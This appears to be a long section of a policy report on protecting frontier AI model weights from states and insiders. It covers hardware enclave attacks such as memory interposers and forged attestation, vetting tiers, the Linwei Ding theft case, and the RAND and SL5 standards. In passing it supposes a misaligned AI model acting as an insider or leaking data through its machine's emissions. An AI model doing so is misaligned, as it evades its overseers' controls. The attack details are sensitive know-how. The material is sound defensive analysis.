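Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the hardware restricts who can read that memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. The second account is more plausible, since it gives a reason and fits Pattern Labs and Anthropic's description of how such accelerators work. If it is right, someone who can probe the memory chips directly can read the weights even with confidential mode on. Such questions are hard for outsiders to settle, because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and,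 as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found, complex and difficult to inspect.

Physical attack is the larger gap. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on server TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Server processors encrypt what they write to memory, but identical data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that an attacker can use this regularity to extract secrets without breaking the cipher. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the type in current servers and against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. The TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts.

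The damage from TEE.fail extends beyond the machine under attack. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack can extract the key that Intel's system uses to certify attestations. An attacker with that key can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine TEE, and a key server that accepts the statement will send that computer the key to the weights. The attack has also been shown to break the attestation of NVIDIA accelerators without anyone touching the accelerator, because that attestation relies on the processor's TEE.

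AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures to the attack because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position in its notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). A full fix would require new hardware that varies the encryption with every write, as an earlier Intel design for consumer processors did. Software countermeasures exist but are likely to be expensive. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

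The vendors' position is defensible in a cloud company's data center, where guards, locks and cameras make it difficult for an attacker to open a server and install a device. It is much harder to defend on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the servers whenever it likes. NVIDIA describes its reference architecture as protecting the model from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. But the version it tested with Fortanix relies on SEV-SNP, and AMD, which makes SEV-SNP, excludes physical attacks from the threats it covers. NVIDIA's claim therefore holds against a customer who attacks through software, but much less against one willing to tamper with the hardware.

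Securing the building doesn't stop every attack on the root of trust, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret seed from which attestation keys are derived on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processor. A developer can refuse to release decryption keys to processors of that generation.

### Tamper detection and erasing keys

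Devices that withstand physical attack exist, but on a small scale. Banks keep payment keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed boxes with sensors that detect drilling, light, or unusual temperature and voltage. When a sensor trips, the module erases its keys, which is called zeroization. Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, so the module doesn't have to wipe terabytes of data before the intruder gets in.

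Erasing the key is not enough to protect a running model, because the decrypted weights are already in memory. The device would also have to overwrite them or cut the power, and memory chips can hold their contents for a short time after losing power. False alarms are tolerable if the key server has another copy of the key, since the developer can inspect the machine and load the weights again. If the device held the only copy, a false alarm from a faulty sensor destroys the model, because its weights can no longer be decrypted.

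The American standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, specifies tamper protection but was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. An accelerator is also much harder to seal than a payment module, because its heavy cooling and fast connections to neighboring chips need paths through the enclosure.

### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would combine a sealed enclosure with a chip that has no way of releasing weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose it because a TEE depends on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. Their module would have these main parts:

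- an accelerator that can perform only the operations needed to run a model, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy data
- a write-once memory for the weights and a separate working memory for prompts, intermediate values and answers, joined only by fixed pathways that carry no weight data into the working memory
- an independent monitor that raises a fault if the chip does anything outside its permitted operations
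- an interface that limits what each answer reveals, for example by withholding the model's reasoning and exact probabilities
- an enclosure that detects intrusion, erases keys and resists attempts to infer secrets from power use or electromagnetic emissions
- attestation and key management, so that a developer can confirm that a module is genuine before loading weights

The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, so an intruder who controlled every other computer in the building would still have no command for requesting the weights. Its simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that the chip follows its most important rules, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor. Someone holding the module could not fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, but could still ask it harmful questions or train a rival model on its answers, which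 is called distillation. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses and say the module will not reach its full value until that problem is solved.

The proposal gives no price. It targets a slowdown of less than 10 percent and identifies designing a fast enough accelerator, rather than paying for the security features, as the likely main difficulty. A developer would have to fund a new chip for a small market, or persuade a chip maker or a government to do so. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against state attackers would by itself take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Because the chip performs only fixed operations, a change in model architecture during those years could make it obsolete before it ships.

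More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts contributed to *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks the module eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. Their support is not entirely independent, because several of them work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments to AI developers. Irregular's chief executive also co-wrote the 2024 RAND report. Gekker and colleagues disclose the company's commercial interest. The technical argument for a smaller, simpler device is sound regardless of these ties, but no module has been finished yet, so nobody has been able to test one by attacking it.

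### Scrambling the layout in software

CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, needs no special hardware. Serving software normally places a model's weights in long, orderly blocks of accelerator memory, so someone who captures the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them over the memory, but the running model can still access them in the right order. It also shapes the traffic between processor and accelerator so that an eavesdropper captures less. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal.

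CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted, and anyone who obtains the map of where each piece went can put them back together. Its stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It can hinder another tenant of the same data center or an eavesdropper on the wiring, but Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, such as a building owner who also runs the hypervisor.

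### When the operator owns the building

The owner of a building can get time alone with the machines, which a data center's guards prevent others from getting. If the owner openly seizes the servers, the developer can stop releasing keys from a key server outside the building. Servers that are already running may keep answering questions, so the owner can use the model for a while without having copied it, but a server that loses power cannot load the weights again. This makes it harder for the owner to use an interposer, because fitting one normally requires switching the server off first.

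The owner is more likely to get the weights if it prepares in secret. It could fit the device before the developer becomes suspicious, or extract an attestation key from one server and use it to impersonate another. In either case, the key server would release the key to the weights as usual, and refusing keys after a seizure would be too late. A developer worried about this would have to inspect the hardware before sending the first key and monitor it afterwards, which partly defeats the purpose of a system meant to work without trusting the owner.

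Encryption delays theft and makes it harder, and how much depends on how well the hardware resists tampering. On today's commercial servers, an attacker mostly needs skill and preparation, since academics needed less than $1,000 of equipment. That may stop an ordinary company, but a state laboratory can buy the same type of server and practice on it beforehand. If a sealed module took two years to open, most models inside it would have lost their commercial value by then, though a two-year-old model could still help someone build a weapon. The server's owner can also copy the encrypted file at the start and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

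## Employees, contractors and other insiders

Encryption keeps weights from people who lack the key, but a developer has to let some of its own people use the weights. Engineers load them to train and test models, technicians repair the servers, and somebody approves the programs that may receive the decryption key. An insider is anyone with such authorized access, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Insiders can get past perimeter defenses by using the permissions they already have. Their logins are valid and their requests resemble ordinary work, so intrusion-detection software has little to find. A limit on outbound data still slows an insider who sends weights over the network, but not one who can change the limit or carry out a drive holding the weights.

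Malicious insiders steal or sabotage on purpose, for money, for a cause or out of a grievance. Coerced insiders act under pressure, for instance because a foreign intelligence service has threatened their relatives, and they may have passed every background check honestly. Careless insiders mean no harm but copy weights to a poorly protected server or describe an unpublished method to a friend. The threat of prison deters some malicious insiders. It is less effective against coerced insiders, who may be more afraid of whoever is threatening them, and it doesn't deter people who don't realize they are breaking a rule.

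### One request to copy a model

A developer can start by limiting how many people may ask to copy a model's weights out of the weight enclave, for example to a test server. If one authorized person in a thousand would steal weights, a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one thief, while a group of 20 has a 2 percent chance.

Two-person approval, or dual authorization, prevents anyone from copying the weights until a second authorized person agrees. If each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief, the chance that the group contains at least two is 26 percent for 1,000 people and about 0.02 percent for 20. These illustrative figures assume that people become thieves independently of one another, which is wrong if one intelligence service recruits both. Thiergart and colleagues require dual authorization for critical operations on weights, and one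 of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. They suggest enforcing the rule technically, for example by giving each person only part of a key. NIST, the American standards agency whose catalog of security controls the SL5 draft builds on, advises organizations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

A signed-code rule allows the enclave's machines to run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, so the engineer can't write a copying script there and run it. The signing rule makes the people who sign code attractive targets, because a malicious change they fail to catch will run as an approved program.

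Logs help only if the engineer can't edit them. The enclave should immediately send each entry to a separate system that other people run. Each entry can also contain a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. When the engineer leaves, the company must immediately cancel all of the engineer's accounts, badges and keys and replace any shared password the engineer knew.

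| Control | Malicious engineer | Coerced engineer | Careless engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Blocked, unless on the list | Blocked, unless on the list, but the coercer will look for someone who is | Blocked, unless on the list |
| Signed code only | Can't run a homemade copying program | Can't run a program the coercer supplies | Can't improvise an unsafe copy |
| Two-person approval | Needs an accomplice or an inattentive approver | Coercer must reach two people or hope for an inattentive approver | Blocked if the approver checks the destination |
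| Log the engineer can't alter | Not blocked, but easier to catch | Not blocked, and little deterred | Not blocked, but the security team can find and delete the copy |
| Removal of access on departure | Blocked after leaving | Blocked after leaving | No forgotten account for others to misuse |

Two-person approval matters most for an engineer on the access list, who could steal weights using the same approved copying program that the developer needs for legitimate transfers. The approver therefore has to know the purpose and destination of each copy, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop checking.

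In the SL5 draft, an insider can also be a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defenses against such a model to overlap substantially with those against states.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software for its supercomputing data centers, so Google gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. According to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), the US Department of Justice's announcement of his indictment, he began uploading files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors alleged that he first copied the contents into new documents, which let him evade Google's software for detecting confidential data leaving its network. They also alleged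 that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding stole more than 2,000 pages. They covered the design of Google's TPU accelerators, its GPU systems and a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list does not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

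In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge found that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out those counts, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is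 appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Strict controls on weights would not have stopped Ding, because he took documents. At trial, his lawyers argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). The jury rejected that defense, but wide access makes theft harder to spot because an engineer opening a file is unremarkable. Canceling his access when he resigned would have been too late, because the files had been in his personal account for months. He downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left. A sentence of under a year is also a weak deterrent for someone who expects to build a company on what he takes.

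Insiders can be a problem at hardware companies too. The Next Web mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged over exports to China.

### Five tiers of staff

The SL5 draft would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Obligations and checks increase with the level.

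| Level | Agreements | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: baseline corporate access | Standard nondisclosure agreement, acceptance of monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same as SenL-1 | Same kinds of periodic checks |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
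| SenL-4 | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorization | Adds interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5: custodians of weights | Adds custodian rules and restrictions after leaving | Same interviews, intensive monitoring, new screening every 13 months |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected network's rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Outside developers' personnel also receive a sensitivity level.

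Ding's case shows that periodic screening may catch little. He had worked at Google for more than two years before the uploads began, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. The uploads then lasted less than the 13 months between screenings at the highest level. The SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs cover what he concealed, but they rely on staff to report honestly, and prosecutors alleged that he had already violated his employment agreement. Catching him would have depended mostly on continuous monitoring. The draft calls for a team from security, human resources, legal and other departments that can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. It also calls for entrances with interlocking doors and more than one form of identification, which would make it harder to use a borrowed badge.

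Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. Their disclosure form, the "Private SF-86", is modeled on the form the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, while the government can search intelligence and police files, and lying on the government's form is a crime. The draft lists classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers as ways to involve the government.

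Private background checks can turn up debts, false references or a criminal record, which may be enough against ordinary thieves. They are unlikely to expose someone whom an intelligence service has prepared for the job, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable of those services. Government clearance can also fail to stop an insider. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he took files from the US National Security Agency as a contractor in 2013. A developer would therefore still need dual authorization and monitoring for staff with full government clearance.

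### Know-how in people's heads

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as new model architectures, training methods and ways of running a finished model faster. These insights are harder to contain than weights, which are a single file that a developer can lock in one place, because the same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it.

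Many insights also take up very little data. A page of notes is about 2 kilobytes, so a limit on outbound data won't stop it, just as it won't stop an encryption key. An employee can also memorize an insight, pass it on in conversation, and still remember it after leaving and losing account access. Participants in the RAND study pointed out that someone could have leaked the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a phone call or a chat at a party.

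Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of insights cut the requirement to an eighth. Stolen insights can also improve every later model a rival builds, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But the rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight, and some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently. The weights are usually more useful to someone who wants help with one weapon, while a well-equipped rival developer might prefer the insights.

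The study identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories, based on a literature search, a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Its 20 experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker. They gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The scores are therefore evidence that these routes are open, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. A major part of the problem is that staff carelessly give away sensitive details in casual conversations and conference talks.

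The researchers propose five insight security levels, matched to the five grades of attacker in RAND's scale for weights. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good corporate practice, such as sharing information only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, divided networks and an insider-threat program. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Each level also requires suitable protection for the weights, because they may reveal some of the techniques behind them.

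The main method is compartmentalization, which means dividing the work so that few people know the whole of an important insight. This limits what any one insider can give away, but many insights are useful only if a large engineering team can apply them.

### What the controls cost

The most immediate drawback is slower research. Engineers must wait for someone to test and sign their code before it can run near the weights, and researchers in separate compartments may repeat each other's mistakes. The SL5 draft reduces the delay by letting experimental code run in confined areas outside the weight enclaves. This approach is less useful for protecting insights, because the experiments themselves may reveal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights.

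Strict vetting could also exclude foreign researchers, on whom American developers rely heavily. The United States generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a developer that needs government vetting for its most sensitive jobs may be unable to fill them with much of its existing staff. Hiring by citizenship or national origin is also largely illegal there unless a law or government contract requires it. Excluded researchers could take their skills and knowledge to rivals.

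Monitoring raises privacy and labor law problems. NIST notes that personnel records help because conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede insider crimes, but it warns of significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. The SL5 draft says to expect monitoring to vary between jurisdictions, so staff with the same access may face different checks in different offices. Post-employment restrictions are hard to enforce in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

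The same monitoring may discourage whistleblowers. In the logs, an employee who argues with managers about safety and collects documents for a regulator can look much like a disgruntled thief. A developer could offer a protected channel to a regulator or an independent board member, outside the security team's control. The channel would add little risk to the weights, because a complaint about dangerous conduct almost never needs to include them. But a complaint about how the developer trained a model may have to describe a technique the developer wants to protect, so the recipient would need secure facilities and vetted staff.

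## Security standards and how far developers meet them

A developer that caps outgoing data, encrypts its weights and vets its staff can still lose the weights through an overlooked backup or maintenance port. A security standard lists everything an organization has to do, so that its staff can work through the list and an outsider can check the result. RAND and the SL5 Task Force published three such designs for AI models in 2026. They differ in which attackers they are meant to stop and how much ordinary work they allow.

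### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. A control is a single requirement, such as having two authorized people approve certain commands. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalog that US federal agencies must follow and most security engineers know. Together, the controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them for developers to introduce in stages over 6 to 12 months.

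That is 5 to 10 controls a week, which would be fast for a company starting from nothing. But much of SP 800-53 covers ordinary matters such as passwords, backups and staff training, and a company that sells software to banks or governments already does a lot of this. The controls that change researchers' daily work will probably take longest.

SL3 does not cover attacks that only states can mount, such as those that draw on a large private stock of unknown software flaws.

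### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also builds on SP 800-53, but it covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and supplier contracts. Later versions will add the rest, starting from the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO contributed, although the draft says contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

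All work on a protected model takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The weight enclaves sit inside this network under tighter rules. The network can extend to several sites, including an office in another city, so researchers don't have to move to the data center.

Encrypted lines join the sites. At each site, traffic passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so a spy who exploits a flaw in one finds only data that the other has encrypted. If each device had a 1 in 20 chance of containing a flaw known to the attacker, the chance that both did would be 1 in 400, provided the flaws were independent. They are not independent if the two makers use the same component or software library. Two devices in a row also break down about twice as often as one, and a failure in either blocks all traffic.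 Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backup lines and whether any long-distance line can resist a top state, however many devices encrypt it.

Traffic that leaves a weight enclave's secure rooms must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even though it is already encrypted. US rules for classified facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

The rooms follow the rules for SCIFs, where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. All equipment is wired, and cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside. When an alarm goes off, guards have five minutes to respond if protected material is out in the open, and 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

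Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and draws power in patterns that depend on the data it is processing. A skilled eavesdropper can sometimes work out secrets, such as encryption keys, from these patterns. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the rooms, separate power conditioning, and another shield around each rack that processes a protected model. The rack shield must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. It also guards against an AI model that deliberately varies its machine's emissions to send messages out. Every opening for cables and cooling makes such a shield harder to build, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a lower figure would be enough.

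A government agency normally accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would do so. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives real assurance. Their doubt is justified, because the person accrediting the facility would work for the company that wants to open it.

Hardware can also arrive compromised. The developer has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, impose its security terms on their subcontractors, and buy from several sources where the market allows. Staff inspect incoming components, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the chips keep the host computer out of protected memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. Testing a sample will reveal a fault that affects a whole batch but can easily miss a few altered chips. If an attacker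 has modified 10 chips out of 10,000 and the developer tests 200, the chance that the sample includes any of the modified chips is about 18 percent.

The draft treats training data as another supply that an attacker could tamper with. Outside data waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available does not stop a sophisticated attacker.

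### A data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that would only run trained models. Because nobody trains or experiments there, its designers can leave out most of the functions an attacker might abuse.

Data would enter and leave through data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical cable with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An intruder who smuggled malicious code in through such a link could receive nothing back through it. But the facility also needs an outgoing link for the model's answers, and weights could leave through that link unless the operator limits or checks the traffic. Diodes also prevent the receiver from confirming what has arrived and requesting lost pieces, as it usually would on the internet, so the sender has to add enough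 redundancy for the receiver to repair errors alone.

RAND would also divide the facility into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others. Engineers would formally verify the protocols the parts use to exchange data. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. It is practical mainly for small components. The landmark seL4 operating-system kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its first proof took about 20 person-years of work. Nevo, the 2024 RAND report's lead author, writes in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies can have code bases of up to billions of lines. RAND therefore wants each component to have as few functions as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits.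 Even then, a proof covers only what is in the specification, so a chip could satisfy it and still leak a key through its power draw.

In exchange, users accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. If someone finds a flaw after the facility opens, the operator can't quickly install an update. RAND recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It says they can be built today with proven technologies, but it also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. The technologies may well be proven separately, but they have not been proven in combination at the scale of a frontier model.

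| | SL3 framework | SL5 draft | Secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organized criminals and insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The most advanced state attackers |
| Main use | Protecting weights in a developer's existing operations | Training, research and internal use of the best models | Running finished models |
| Main restrictions | 262 controls, introduced in stages | No outside network, shielded rooms, only signed code near the weights | One-way links, fixed software, restricted access |
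| Time needed | 6 to 12 months | Capability by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate | Possible now, according to RAND, but detailed design is still to come |

### What ordinary standards miss

Many developers already follow general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines the most common ones, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, as applied to a data center where a single company trains frontier models. It concludes that they work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training.

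The first difficulty is detecting and investigating attacks. Ordinary standards rely heavily on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network or crosses between its sections. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, in volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The links between chips also have nowhere to place an inspection device. When something looks suspicious, operators have a reason to delay investigating, because stopping the cluster wastes expensive computing time.

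Checkpoints are another weak spot. These are portable copies of the unfinished model's weights, which the software saves during training so that a breakdown doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would produce 2,160 copies unless the system deleted old ones. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems.

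Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely. These controllers usually have their own network, and an attacker who takes over that network may be able to spread across the whole cluster. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, adds that weights can leave through the management network as well as the main one. A cap on the main connection would not slow that theft, so the developer has to cap both.

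NIST has begun to fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft numbered SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance. It divides both into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The access zone differs most in its exposure, because in an AI data center it also handles a stream of requests to the models and fetches data from external systems, some of it while the model is answering. Customers may share hardware, so a malicious one could try to break out of its virtual machine and access another customer's memory. The clusters are also so large that parts fail daily or even hourly and anomalies are very hard to detect in real time.

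The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to separate work, so the draft does not yet have counterparts to most of the SL5 draft's physical rules. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026, and the guidance is voluntary. The law firm Wiley notes in its summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, that the draft divides responsibility among data center operators, their tenants and the owners of models, but covers operators in the most detail. A developer that rents its machines would therefore need a contract specifying what each party must secure.

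The Foundation for American Innovation recommends extending SP 800-53 rather than writing a new standard. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have both extended it, which should make their work easier to combine with whatever NIST adopts.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety policy that mentions weight security. The table lists their promises as of 2025. Some may no longer apply, because companies revise these policies often and Anthropic has replaced its 2025 version.

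| Developer | Promise in its 2025 policy | Attacker it had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A special security standard for models that could substantially help someone build biological or chemical weapons | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that single out the company |
| OpenAI | Stronger controls for models that reach its "High" capability level | None named |
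| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for models that give substantial help with mass-casualty attacks, and higher levels for some models that could automate AI research | Those of the matching RAND level |
| Meta | Restricted access and protection against theft for its riskiest models, as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | None named |
| xAI | Security sufficient to prevent theft of its model | A motivated attacker that is not a state |

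None of the five developers promised to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo criticizes Google DeepMind for settling on SL2 for models that could help cause mass deaths, because SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. He also writes that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI's policy did list kinds of control, such as access management and outside audits. But the policy doesn't name the attackers these controls are meant to stop, so nobody can judge whether they are strong enough.

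A company's account of what it has already done is better evidence than a promise, though the company still chooses what to disclose. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its special standard to Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data, but outsiders could not check whether they worked. IAPS recounts that OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and did not tell the authorities, because it judged that the intruder was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. That judgment may have been correct, but an intelligence service could make an operation look like the work of one person.

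The usual outside audits, SOC 2 examinations and ISO 27001 certifications, check a company's general security management. The Foundation for American Innovation found both standards, among others, unsuited to AI training, so a clean report is little evidence that a state could not copy the weights. An audit against RAND's SL3 controls would be far more informative. But a developer that began implementing those controls on the day RAND published them would finish between February and August 2027, so there has not yet been time for an audit of the full set.

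Someone also has to make companies act on what auditors find. RAND has looked to the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for examples, because regulators there already enforce security standards. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a nuclear plant's design stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its chips, software and model within a year or two. Inspectors would have to update their checklists to keep up.

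### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duty by other means.

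A signatory has to state which attackers its security should stop, and must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. That is close to SL3. The code then lists measures for weights that the developer has not published:

- an internal register of every device and location that holds them
- strong encryption in storage and in transit
- access only for people and programs that need it, with a review at least every six months
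- hardened interfaces, for instance with limits on the rate of output
- background checks for people who could obtain the weights

Developers can use other measures that achieve the same goals. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. The code's security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

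California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unpublished weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing and following a modest plan.

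SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report under that provision if a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model without causing such harm. IAPS recommends that federal incident reporting for critical infrastructure cover AI data centers, which could close this gap.

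New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of these texts, only the EU code has a substantial list of security measures, and none requires SL5.

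### Whether a working system can resist a top state

Critics of SL5 object that no computer system in daily use can keep out the most capable states, so a developer would spend heavily and lose its weights anyway. Some evidence supports them. IAPS notes that foreign intelligence services often breach even high-security government systems, and that Chinese state groups have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or years. Nevo, who favors SL5, accepts that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

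Much of this record comes from systems that serve many people, connect to other networks and change constantly. Nevo's statement allows for a facility that gives up some use in return for better defense, and RAND proposes this trade for its inference center. The objection is therefore strong against a chatbot with 100 million users and daily software updates, but weaker against an isolated enclave with a few hundred users and owners who accept slower work.

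Weights are also much larger than the usual targets of espionage. A spy may need only a few documents, whereas a thief of weights has to move terabytes, which is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". Estimates based on past breaches of government networks therefore probably overstate the risk of bulk theft over a network that caps outgoing data, though those breaches are a fair guide to the risk for encryption keys and research notes.

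An imperfect defense can still be useful. A developer that could stop the 100 or more standard operations a top state runs each year, but not its few top-priority ones, would be much safer than one that could stop neither, because the state would have to give up something else to attack it.

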